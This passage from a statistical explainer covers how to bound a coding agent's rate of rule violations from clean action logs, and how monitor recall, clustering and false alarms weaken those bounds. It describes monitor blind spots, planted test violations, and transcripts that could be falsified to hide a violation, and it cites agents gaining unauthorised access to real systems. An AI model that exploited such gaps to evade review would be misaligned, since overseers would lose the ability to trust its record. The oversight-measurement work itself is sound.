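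Small counts above zero cause a less obvious error. For one violation in a million actions, this formula gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1 + 1.645 × √1, or 2.6 per million. The correct bound for a million actions with no violations is 3.0 per million. A company that switched from the exact method to the approximation when it found its first violation would report a smaller upper bound than if it had found none.

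In Hanley's example, there are three cases of a disease in 2,500 person-years, which is the number of people multiplied by the years each was observed. The exact 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 35.1 cases per 10,000 person-years, while the approximation runs from −1.6 to 25.6. Its lower limit is impossible because a rate can't be negative, and its upper limit is far too low. The approximation goes wrong because a count can't fall below zero, so its distribution is lopsided when the average is small. It also estimates the spread from the observed count, but the spread would be larger if the true rate were near the upper limit. With 100 events, the two intervals nearly agree, with the approximate one running from 80 to 120 and the exact one from 81 to 122.

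The Wilson interval, a better approximation that *Physical AI* recommends alongside the exact interval, also gives an upper bound that is slightly too low for a clean log. Its one-sided 95% bound is about 2.7/n, and an agent with that violation rate would produce a clean log 6.7% of the time instead of 5%. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for repeated pass-or-fail tests of AI agents, proves its error guarantee with the Clopper–Pearson interval but uses Wilson in practice, on the ground that its coverage is similar. That is reasonable for routine software testing, but a claim that depends on a few violations should use the exact limits, which any spreadsheet can compute.

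### A good agent can fail the test

The calculation so far limits the chance that an agent whose violation rate is too high passes the test, which protects the customer. The supplier faces the opposite error, where an agent that meets the claim fails because it commits a violation during the test.

With n = 3/p and no violations allowed, an agent whose true violation rate is below the tolerated rate will often fail the test. At a third of the tolerated rate, it will commit one violation on average during the test, so its chance of passing is e^(−1), or 37%. At a tenth of the tolerated rate, the average is 0.3 violations and the chance of passing is 74%. To pass 90% of the time, the agent's rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the tolerated rate.

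The good agent is more likely to fail a longer test that still allows no violations, because it has more chances to commit one. A longer test that allows a few violations avoids this problem. In every row of the table below, an agent that violates its limits at the tolerated rate has only a 5% chance of passing, but the good agents' chance of passing rises with each row.

| Violations allowed | Actions needed | Agent at a third of p passes | Agent at a tenth of p passes |
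|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/p | 37% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74/p | 53% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30/p | 65% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.75/p | 74% | 99% |
| 7 | 13.15/p | 92% | over 99.9% |

To plan a test, the company needs the tolerated rate p and the rate it believes its agent achieves. It decides how often an agent that good should pass, then takes the first row that meets this target. Before anyone reads the log, it fixes the number of actions and the number of violations allowed.

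Suppose the tolerated rate is 1 in a million and the company wants a 90% chance of passing. If it believes its agent's rate is a tenth of the tolerated rate, it should log 4.74 million actions and allow one violation among them, which takes about 14 months. If it believes the rate is a third of the tolerated rate, it has to log 13.15 million actions and allow seven violations, which takes more than three years. A company that cannot wait that long can accept a higher risk of failing, loosen the claim or improve the agent.

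When the log already exists, n is fixed, and the company can only calculate the chance that the log will support its claim. The branch rule allows up to four violations in a million actions. An agent that commits one violation per 200,000 actions is twice as good as the claim requires, but it will average five violations in a million actions and has only a 44% chance of committing four or fewer. Most of the time, its log would leave a true claim undecided. Customers should not treat an undecided result as evidence that the agent is bad.

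If the company planned for a clean log of 3/p actions and finds one violation, it must not extend the log to 4.74/p as though that had been the plan. Doing so gives an agent with too high a rate a second chance to pass, which raises its total chance of passing above 5%.

### The Bayesian calculation

A confidence bound does not give the probability that this agent's rate is low. To calculate that probability, the company has to choose a prior distribution for the rate. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior at each rate by the chance of a clean log at that rate, then rescales the results to total 100%, which gives the posterior distribution.

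Under the uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n clean actions, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds some value x is (1 − x)^(n+1). Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about 3/(n + 1), which for a million actions is again 3 per million. The number is the same as before, but it now describes how probable different rates are. As Cook (2010) remarks in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, a Bayesian can say "in clear conscience" that the rate is probably below 3/n.

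The drawback is having to defend the prior. A uniform prior implies a 50% chance that the agent breaks its limits on more than half of its actions, and nobody who believed that would deploy it. Winkler and colleagues object to such priors for this reason. They also object to the label "noninformative", which statisticians use for priors meant to have little influence on the result, because several priors with that label give different answers when the count is zero.

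The Jeffreys prior is the best-known alternative. It weights each rate p in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which favors rates near 0 and 1, and it gives the same result when the rate is expressed on another scale, such as odds. After a clean log of n actions, its 95% upper limit is about 1.92/n. For the coding agent, this gives a limit of 1.9 violations per million instead of 3 from the same log.

In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) favour the uniform prior, one of only two common noninformative priors that agree with the rule of three. A company making a public claim has a practical reason to avoid the Jeffreys limit, or at least not to call it a 95% confidence bound. An agent with a true rate of 2 per million would produce a clean log of a million actions 13.5% of the time, and each time the Jeffreys limit would be too low. A company that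 wants to use the Jeffreys limit should say so before reading the log and also report the limit from the uniform prior.

Priors based on real knowledge can change the answer much more. For the new contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues chose a prior whose average risk equalled the old agent's and which gave a 95% chance that the risk was below five times that level. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. Most of that difference came from the prior, so an organisation that uses such a prior has to justify it with evidence from outside the log.

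Another way to measure the evidence is to compare how likely the log is at two specific rates, leaving other beliefs aside. After 3/p clean actions, the log is about 4.5 times as likely at half the tolerated rate as at the tolerated rate. Kaur calculates that raising this ratio to 10 takes about 4.6/p clean actions, and raising it to 100 takes about 9.2/p. A log that just meets the 95% standard therefore does little to distinguish an agent at the tolerated rate from one at half that rate.

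### An upper bound is a poor estimate

The upper bound can overstate the rate when people use it as a cautious estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes an example from medicine. Regulators want companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that did not occur in trials and were found only after the drug went on sale. If the trials were small, 3/n is large, and the official frequency can be higher than the true one.

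The rule-of-three bound, though meant to be conservative, can also understate risk when it is used in a further calculation. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the subject when Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The family wanted to know how likely she was to have the disorder. Using the bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a probability of just under 2%, while using the average of the posterior distribution gave about 5%. The bound gave the lower probability because the higher the assumed false-positive rate, the more likely it is that a positive result is false.

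The company could make the same mistake with a monitor that watches its coding agent. Suppose the monitor has never raised a false alarm. If the company uses the upper bound on the monitor's false-alarm rate to judge the first alarm, it will underestimate the chance that the violation is real.

### The chance that the next actions are clean

Customers care less about the violation rate than about whether the agent will commit a violation while working for them. The Bayesian method gives a single probability of this by averaging over the posterior distribution of the rate. The confidence method gives only a separate probability for each possible rate.

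With a uniform prior, the chance of n clean actions, before anyone has seen any of them, is the average of (1 − p)^n over all rates from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m clean actions is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m actions are clean, given that the first n were:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half. After 250,000 clean actions, the coding agent has about a 50% chance that its next 250,000 will all be clean. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance is close to √(n / (n + m)), which is 71% here.

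| Further actions | Chance that all are clean, uniform prior | Chance that all are clean, Jeffreys prior | Chance that all are clean if the true rate is 3 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 91% | 95% | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 71% | 5% |
| 10,000,000 | 9% | 30% | almost 0% |

The last column shows the worst case that the 95% confidence bound allows. The two Bayesian columns are higher because most of the posterior probability lies at rates well below 3 per million.

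The same reasoning shows that the rule of three's bound, 3 in n, limits the average number of violations in the next n actions to three. Tuyl and colleagues point out that the actual number also varies by chance, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to treat three as the most to expect. Under a uniform prior, the next n actions will contain no violations with probability 1/2, one with probability 1/4, two with probability 1/8, and so on. The chance of more than three is about 6%, and the chance of more than four is about 3%, so they suggest a "Rule of Four" for the number of future events.

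The gap between the methods depends on what the company has promised. If the customer will run another million actions and accepts a 5% chance of any violation, the confidence method requires a violation rate below about 5 in 100 million, which takes close to 60 million clean actions to show. With a uniform prior, the formula above gives a 95% chance of no violations after 19 million clean actions, and with the Jeffreys prior after about 9 million. The confidence method needs more because the customer's risk must be acceptable even at the upper bound on the rate, whereas the Bayesian methods require it to be acceptable only on average over the rates that the prior and the log leave plausible. A customer who accepts one of the smaller numbers is relying on the prior in place of the additional clean actions.

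## Count independent opportunities instead of log lines

The coding agent's clean log supports a weaker claim than an upper bound of 3 violations per million actions. That bound comes from the rule of three, which here treats each log line as an independent chance of a violation. But the lines come from only 10,000 tasks, the agent had the same model, prompt and tools in all of them, and many of its actions could not have broken a given rule.

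### Why violations come in clusters

If the coding agent misreads an instruction at its tenth action, it may act on the misreading for the next 90. Its mistakes also stay in its context, the text that the model reads before each new action, and seeing them can lead to more mistakes, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. Showing a model only its most recent turns reduced the effect, but asking it to check its own work did not fully remove the effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises these results as showing that the effect appeared regardless of model size but disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The models' task was to look up values and keep a running sum, so the effect on boundary violations could be weaker or stronger.

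Episodes that share a configuration also tend to turn out alike. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran an agent five times in each of 432 configurations on four scientific tasks. On one task, estimating the redshift of galaxies, the agent finished in time in 76% of runs. If every run had the same chance of finishing in time, independent of the others, all five would have done so in about 26% of configurations, and none would have in fewer than 0.1%. The actual figures were 55% and 5%. Chance still mattered, since repeated runs of the same configuration had different outcomes about 42% of the time across the four tasks.

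Similar tasks also often arrive together. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes how a series of related inputs can make ordinary software fail repeatedly. Twenty bug reports about the same part of a program could make the coding agent fail repeatedly too.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for clustered data, the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work in 1965. It is the variance of an estimate from clustered data divided by the variance from equally many independent observations. With m actions in each episode, it is

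1 + (m − 1)ρ

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of total variance that lies between episodes. It is 0 if actions in the same episode are no more alike than actions in different episodes, and 1 if all actions in an episode have the same outcome. When violations are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second action picked at random from an episode is a violation if the first one was.

Suppose ρ is 0.05. If one of the coding agent's 100 actions in an episode is a violation, each of the other 99 has about a 5% chance of being one too. A typical violation therefore occurs in an episode with an average of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, violations. When violations come in batches of about six, the same violation rate affects only about a sixth as many episodes as it would if violations were independent, so a log with no violations is more likely. Dividing 1,000,000 actions by 5.95 gives an effective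 sample size of about 168,000, which raises the upper bound from 3 to about 18 per million.

This changes the verdict on the branch rule, for which the company tolerates 10 violations per million actions. Any ρ above about 0.024 pushes the bound past that limit. At ρ = 0.05, the company would need 1.8 million clean actions for the branch rule instead of 300,000, and about 360 million for the data rule, or roughly 90 years of logs.

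Kaur cautions that using an effective sample size in a formula for independent trials is only an approximation, and prefers the beta-binomial model, which gives each episode its own violation rate. With ρ = 0.05, that model gives a bound of about 8.5 per million, just low enough to support the branch claim. The bound is lower because the model implies that nearly half of the episodes with violations contain only one, so the same number of violations affects more episodes. The design effect gives the worst case, since no pattern of rare violations with this ρ leads to a bound above 18 per million if episodes are independent and equally long. A company with no evidence about the pattern should use the higher bound.

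When episodes differ in length, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* recommends the average length as a reasonable value for m. This works badly if the lengths differ greatly. If half the episodes had 10 actions and half had 190, the average length would still be 100, but it would be 181 if each episode were weighted by its number of actions. Using 181 for m gives a design effect of 10 and a bound of 30 per million.

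### A clean log cannot reveal ρ

To estimate ρ, the company would have to compare variation within episodes with variation between them. A clean log has neither, because every action has the same outcome, so it fits ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 equally well.

Clustered standard errors, a common correction in AI evaluation, fail for the same reason. They estimate uncertainty from the differences between clusters, and a clean log has none. Even when outcomes vary, they need many clusters; *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several methods on simulated evaluations with clustered questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

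The company therefore has to estimate ρ from data other than the clean log. It could use older logs that contain violations, or tests that push the agent towards the boundary. It could also use attempts that a safeguard blocked. If most of those came from a few episodes, executed violations would probably cluster as well.

Published values of ρ vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Because ρ was 0.258, the 2,400 answers were worth only 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.9, which widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) had agents repeat the same tasks, usually 64 times, and found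 values from 0.30 to 0.77.

These values describe answers to related questions or repeated runs of a task, so the company can't simply adopt one for violations within an episode. It should report how its bound depends on ρ:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of actions | Upper bound per million actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 503,000 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 168,000 | 18 |
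| 0.25 | 25.75 | 39,000 | 77 |
| 0.9 | 90.1 | 11,000 | 270 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 300 |

### Count episodes or configurations

A company that cannot justify a value of ρ can count episodes instead of actions. Each episode counts once, according to whether it contains a violation, so correlation among its actions no longer matters. With 10,000 clean episodes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the share of episodes that contain a violation.

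The claim then becomes a rate per task, such as "Fewer than 1 task in 1,000 involves a push to the wrong branch." The log supports this claim if tasks are independent, whatever ρ is within them. Many customers will find it easier to use than a rate per action, but it counts a task with 50 violations the same as a task with one.

Violations and opportunities must be counted in the same unit. Kaur gives an example from the safety report on Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with a harmful response, a rate of 4 in 328 prompts. Readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users, because the report omits how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

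A unit's outcome should not depend on the units before it. If the coding agent starts each task in a fresh workspace with no memory of earlier tasks, the episode is a reasonable unit. If it keeps notes from one task to the next, all the tasks that share those notes may have to count as one. Similarly, when an expert tests a model by attacking it with a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last response, Kaur counts them as one trial. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the model's answers to them as one unit. Counting every answer separately would have inflated one of the paper's samples more than a hundredfold.

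Whether to count configurations depends on the company's claim. If the claim covers only configuration 14, any flaw in that configuration is part of the violation rate estimated from the log, and the company can count episodes. If the claim is that its agents stay within their limits in any configuration it releases, each configuration is one trial. Fourteen configurations with no violations would give an upper bound of 19% on the share of configurations that have a violation in a log of this length. A single configuration with no violations would give a bound of 95%, which is practically no information.

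Running varied tasks provides more evidence than repeating the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance of an average score into a part that shrinks only with more tasks and a part that shrinks with the total number of runs. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. The company would also learn more from new tasks than from repeating old ones, provided the new tasks resemble what customers will ask for.

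### When all episodes share a hidden cause

Suppose the company builds every workspace for the coding agent from one template, and 10% of such templates have a faulty network filter. Every episode leaks data if the filter is faulty, and none does if it works. The chance of a clean log is then 90%, whether the log holds a thousand actions or a billion. All 10,000 episodes amount to one observation about templates, because a clean log shows that this template works, but the next one the company builds still has a 10% chance of a fault.

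Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example of a shared cause. All four cases of unauthorised access to real systems came from one partner's tests, which a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

Salako and Zhao model dependence between trials with two numbers: the failure rate x, and the chance λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals x, the trials are independent and the chance of n clean trials is (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, all trials succeed or fail together, and the chance of n clean trials is 1 − x for every n. A system that fails 1 in 10,000 trials would then pass a test of any length with probability 99.99%.

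They also calculated how confident a cautious assessor could be without knowing whether the trials are independent. In their example, the assessor thought there was a 5% chance that successive results were positively correlated. As clean trials accumulated, the lowest confidence compatible with the assessor's beliefs at first rose almost as fast as it would under independence, then levelled off and fell towards zero. This happens because a very long clean run becomes unlikely for any system with independent failures, even a good one, but stays just as likely for a bad system whose trials all succeed or fail together.

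This cautious calculation is deliberately a worst case and ignores the possibility that the system has no faults. Preliminary results suggest that allowing for this possibility brings the result much closer to that of the ordinary calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that the effect of assuming independence ranges from little or none to too large to ignore.

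A hidden cause can also lead a company to underestimate how often an agent would complete a forbidden task if the company tests each step separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives an example with two steps that both succeed when a hidden condition holds and fail otherwise. If the condition holds 1% of the time, the agent completes the task 1% of the time, but multiplying the two success rates gives 0.01%.

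To learn about a suspected common cause, the company has to vary it. It could build 60 templates independently and run the agent in each. If none leaked, the upper bound on the share of faulty templates would be about 5%. For something as simple as a network filter, inspecting the filter is quicker.

### Count only actions that could have broken the rule

An agent that reads files all day provides no evidence that it obeys a ban on external email. The same problem arises with nuclear protection systems, which act only when something goes wrong in the reactor. Engineers therefore measure the probability of failure on demand, and a year without an emergency adds no trials. According to *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016), the primary protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station was tested with 5,000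 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Each test could count as independent because the system normally resets after shutting down the reactor.

An agent's equivalent of a demand is an exposure, a situation in which it could have crossed the boundary. The company should list the exposed actions separately for each rule. For the rule against sending data to outside services, the list might include uploads, web requests and shell commands with network access. If these make up 2% of the log, the coding agent had 20,000 exposed actions, and the upper bound is 3 in 20,000, or 150 violations per million exposed actions.

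If 2% of the actions in a future customer's work are also exposed, this bound comes to 3 violations per million actions of all kinds, the same as before. But for a customer whose agent uses the network in 40% of its actions, it comes to 60 per million. Quoting 3 per million to both customers would understate the second customer's bound by a factor of 20.

Clustering also raises this bound. If each episode has two exposed actions, a ρ of 0.05 raises it only to 157 per million exposed actions. If the 20,000 exposed actions come from 1,000 episodes with 20 each, the same ρ raises it to 292. In the second case, counting episodes would give a bound of 3 in 1,000, because the other 9,000 episodes had no exposed actions.

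The company has to decide how strictly to define exposure. The coding agent could misuse a credential in almost any shell command, but it has a reason to do so only when its own credential doesn't give it the access it needs. If that happened in 50 of the 10,000 episodes, the upper bound on the rate of misuse in those episodes is about 6%. This is far less impressive than 3 per million, but it is the rate a security team is likely to ask about. Blocked attempts can help find these episodes, since each one shows that the agent had a reason and an opportunity.

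The company should finalize its list of exposed actions before it looks for violations. Zhao's email claim, for example, covers only emails with attachments sent outside the firm. The company should leave doubtful actions out of the denominator, because including actions that could not have broken the rule makes the bound too low. If an excluded action turns out to be a violation, it still counts as one, and the company has to correct its list.

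### Split the log by kind of use

Exposed actions can still differ in risk. In the 1990s, the software engineer John Musa promoted the operational profile, the complete set of a system's functions with their probabilities of occurrence (Musa, 1999). In one telephone system from his slides, answered voice calls without a pager make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17% and faxes 15%. With such a profile, testers can test each function about as often as customers will use it.

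An agent's profile could list its tasks, its tools and the groups of people who use it. In *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, Juhlin (1992) split a profile into a configuration profile and a usage profile to reduce the wide variation among customers to a manageable set of test environments. The company could likewise group customers by the tools and permissions they give the agent, then record what each group asks it to do.

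Dividing a log into such groups, called strata, shows where the evidence is thin. Suppose the coding agent's 10,000 clean episodes consist of three kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Episodes in the log | Share of the log | Upper bound per 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 7,000 | 70% | 4.3 |
| Small features | 2,900 | 29% | 10 |
| Database changes | 100 | 1% | 295 |

The log contains little evidence about database changes, even though the overall bound is 3 in 10,000. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks with database changes involves a violation, the company needs about 3,000 such tasks without a violation. These tasks make up 1% of the total, so collecting that many would take seven and a half years.

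Finer strata require more episodes to reach the same bounds. Ten kinds of task, five tools and four user groups make 200 combinations with an average of 50 episodes each, and 50 clean episodes give a bound of about 6%. If the company wants 95% confidence that all its bounds hold at once, it must also raise the confidence level of each. With three strata, it can do this by replacing the 3 in the rule of three with 4.1. Separating kinds of use makes sense only if their violation rates probably differ and their shares may change.

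### Reweight the log for a different customer

A clean log supports the overall bound only for the mix of tasks it contains. Suppose a new customer will use the coding agent for 55% bug fixes, 25% small features and 20% database changes. Bishop and Povyakalo derive a bound for a new mix like this from a failure-free record.

Let n₁, n₂ and so on be the number of clean episodes in each stratum, and q₁, q₂ and so on the unknown violation rates. The chance of a clean log is about e^(−(q₁n₁ + q₂n₂ + ...)). For this to be at least 5%, the sum in the exponent can be at most 3. In other words, the log allows a total of three expected violations, but doesn't show which strata they belong to. The worst case for the new customer puts all three in the stratum where the customer's share of use, p, is largest relative to the number of logged episodes. The upper bound is therefore

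3 × the largest value of p/n

For database changes, p/n is 0.20/100, far higher than for the other two kinds of task. The bound is therefore 60 in 10,000 episodes, 20 times the bound for the logged mix. Only 500 of the 10,000 logged episodes fit this customer's mix: all 100 database changes, 275 bug fixes and 125 small features.

Collecting more violation-free episodes in the weakest stratum lowers the bound most efficiently. With 1,900 more database changes and no violation, the customer's bound would fall back to 3 in 10,000. Bishop and Povyakalo give a similar example with 3,000 tests, only six of which cover one rare kind of demand. If that kind became 10 percentage points more common, the bound could rise 51-fold. Adding 300 tests of that kind limits the increase to a factor of about 2.3, and adding 300 tests of each of the five kinds prevents it.

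Reweighting assumes that the violation rate within each stratum stays the same. This assumption fails if the new customer's database changes are riskier than the logged ones, for example because they involve live customer records. Reweighting also cannot estimate the violation rate in a stratum with no logged actions. If 5% of a customer's tasks are of a kind that the agent has never done, every one of them could involve a violation, so the upper bound on that customer's violation rate is at least 5%.

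## Allow for violations that the review missed

All the bounds so far assume that the reviewers found every violation in the log. If they miss some, the agent looks better than it would after a careful review. Suppose the coding agent commits 10 violations per million actions, each independent of the others. In a log of a million actions, reviewers who catch every violation would almost always find at least one, but reviewers who catch only a tenth of them on average would find none 37% of the time.

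### Divide the bound by the recall

Recall, written s, is the share of real violations that a review finds. If the agent commits violations at rate p, the reviewers find them at rate ps. After n clean actions, the rule of three limits ps to 3/n, so the upper bound on the violation rate is

3/(ns)

With a recall of 50%, the coding agent's million clean actions support a bound of 6 violations per million instead of 3.

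| Recall | Upper bound after 1,000,000 clean actions | Clean actions needed for the branch rule | Clean actions needed for the data rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 per million | 300,000 | 60 million |
| 90% | 3.3 per million | 333,000 | 67 million |
| 50% | 6.0 per million | 600,000 | 120 million |
| 30% | 10 per million | 1 million | 200 million |
| 10% | 30 per million | 3 million | 600 million |

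The branch rule tolerates 10 violations per million actions. If actions are independent, the existing log supports the claim that the agent stays within that limit as long as the reviewers find at least 30% of violations. When the review does find violations, the bound is still divided by the share of violations that reviewers find. Two confirmed violations in a million actions give a bound of 6.30 per million if reviewers find every violation and 12.6 if they find half.

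Low recall weakens the period claim, that no violation occurred during the three months, even more. If the log contains M violations and reviewers with recall s miss each one independently, they miss all of them with probability (1 − s)^M. At 90% recall, they would miss a single violation 10% of the time, so a clean review doesn't rule one out at 95% confidence. At 50% recall, it doesn't rule out four violations. Supporting the period claim at 95% confidence therefore requires a recall of at least 95%, regardless of the log's length.

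### Plant violations and count how many the review finds

If reviewers find no violations in a log, the company can't tell whether there were none or the reviewers missed them. It can measure recall, the share of violations that reviewers catch, by planting violations in the log and counting how many they report. It keeps a list of the planted violations so that it can exclude them when it counts the real ones.

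If the reviewers find all m planted violations, the 95% lower bound on their recall is 0.05^(1/m), by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Finding all 59 of 59 gives a bound of 95%. If they miss one of the 59, the bound falls to 92%, and the company would have needed 93 planted violations, with only one missed, to show 95% recall.

| Recall to show at 95% confidence | Planted violations, if the review finds all | Planted violations, if it misses one |
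|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Proving very high recall is rarely worthwhile for a rate claim. Proving 99% recall instead of 90% takes ten times as many planted violations and lowers the coding agent's bound only from 3.3 to 3.0 per million. The company would do better to plant a wider variety of violations. If all 59 planted violations are pushes to the wrong branch, finding them is no evidence that the reviewers would notice a leak of customer data. Each rule needs its own set of planted violations, including some that look like ordinary work.

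The planted violations also have to look real in every record that the reviewers consult. If a fake push appears in the agent's log but not in the repository server's, reviewers can tell from the mismatch that it was planted. It is safer to have an agent carry out the forbidden action in a test workspace with worthless data, so that all the systems record it normally. The reviewers shouldn't know the number or location of the planted violations, and some should appear late in a long review shift, when reviewers are least attentive.

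The company needs the recall of the whole review, from the raw log to a person's verdict. Suppose a monitor (a model that reads logs and flags suspicious actions) reads 95% of the log and flags 90% of the violations in that part. A second filter keeps 90% of those flagged violations, and people correctly confirm 95% of the violations that reach them. The recall is the product of these four rates, about 73%. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises Anthropic's published figures because they show how often the monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks pass through the later filters and reach a human reviewer.

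Any of the stages can fail without anyone noticing. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its misuse classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags from an automated check for flawed training environments. A company that tests only its monitor would miss such mistakes by reviewers.

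### Audit a sample of the unflagged actions

Planted violations test only for the kinds of misconduct that somebody thought of. To find other kinds, the company can take a random sample of unflagged actions and examine them much more thoroughly, for example by comparing each with outside records.

This works well when violations are fairly common. Suppose a monitor flags some actions in a log of a million, and people confirm 80 of the flagged actions as minor violations. An audit of 10,000 unflagged actions then finds two more. The sample covers about 1% of the unflagged actions, so the best estimate is that the monitor missed 200 violations and its recall is 80/280, or 29%. But the 95% upper limit for a count of two is 6.3, so the monitor could have missed as many as 630, and its recall could be as low as 11%.

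A random audit is unlikely to catch rare violations. If the company audits 3,000 unflagged actions from the million and finds nothing, as many as 1,000 missed violations could still be in the rest. It would do better to sample only exposed actions, those that could have broken the rule. The coding agent had 20,000 of these for the data rule. If an audit of 3,000 of them finds no leaks, at most 18 missed leaks could remain, and auditing all 20,000 may be feasible.

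An audit's bound on missed violations is only as reliable as the auditors' ability to detect them. Auditors who use the same method as the original reviewers will probably overlook the same violations. If a transcript has been falsified to hide a violation, auditors cannot find the violation by reading the transcript, whatever method they use.

### Combine the two uncertainties

The corrected bound depends on two uncertain quantities, the rate at which reviewers find violations and their recall. For the coding agent, dividing 3 per million by 95%, the lower bound on recall, gives 3.15 per million. But the bounds on the two quantities each hold with 95% confidence, so each can be wrong up to 5% of the time, and the result is guaranteed only 90% confidence.

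To restore 95% confidence, the company divides the permitted 5% error between the log and the recall. If each gets 2.5%, the 3.00 in the rule of three becomes 3.69 and the lower bound on recall after 59 out of 59 becomes 93.9%, which gives 3.9 violations per million. An uneven split works better here because recall is known more precisely. Allowing 4.5% for the log and 0.5% for the recall gives 3.10/0.914, or 3.4 per million. The company has to choose the split before it reads the log.

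This method is cautious but needs no assumption about how the two errors are related. A Bayesian calculation with uniform priors for both quantities gives 3.05 per million, so uncertainty about recall hardly matters after 59 successes. If the company had planted only five violations and the reviewers had found them all, the even split would give 7.7 per million.

### Correct for false alarms

So far, we have assumed that every reported violation is real. But a monitor also flags harmless actions, and if nobody checks its flags, the count includes these false alarms and still leaves out the violations the monitor missed. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and their standard correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

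Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. Let p be the true rate, s the recall (which epidemiologists call sensitivity) and c the specificity, the share of harmless cases that the test correctly passes. The test flags a share s of the true cases and a share 1 − c of the others, so the observed rate of flags is

f = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

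Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate study, the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. The corrected estimate is 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because that study measured specificity in only 32 people without HIV.

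The difficulty is much worse when violations are rare. Suppose a monitor with the error rates that Anthropic reported for auto mode, 17% missed and 0.4% false alarms, flags 4,100 of the coding agent's million actions. About 4,000 of those flags would be false alarms, and from the remaining 100 or so the formula gives a violation rate of about 120 per million. But the 0.4% comes from 10,000 tool calls, about 40 of them wrongly blocked, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.29% to 0.54%. The formula gives 1,500 violations per million at the low end of that range and a negative number at the high end.

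Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that negative estimates are common and that users often treat the test's accuracy as known exactly. The usual intervals also become unreliable near zero. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) reports simulations with a true rate of 1% and a specificity of 99%, in which nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only about 90% of the time. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) compared several methods at a true rate of 0.4%, which is still 400 times the rate that the branch rule allows. Only the paper's own exact method and one other performed well.

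The practical answer is to have people check every flag. If they reject all the false alarms and keep all the real violations, c equals 1 and the estimator reduces to f/s, the same division by recall as before. This takes reviewers' time, especially at a more sensitive setting. The fast first stage of auto mode missed 6.6% of Anthropic's real cases, compared with 17% for the full pipeline, but it wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls. On a million actions, that would be 85,000 false alarms to check, compared with 4,000 for the full pipeline. Nobody is waiting for an answer when a company reviews an old log, so the company can use a more sensitive setting than a live safeguard could, if it has enough people to check the flags properly.

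### Measured recall ranges from 14% to 94%

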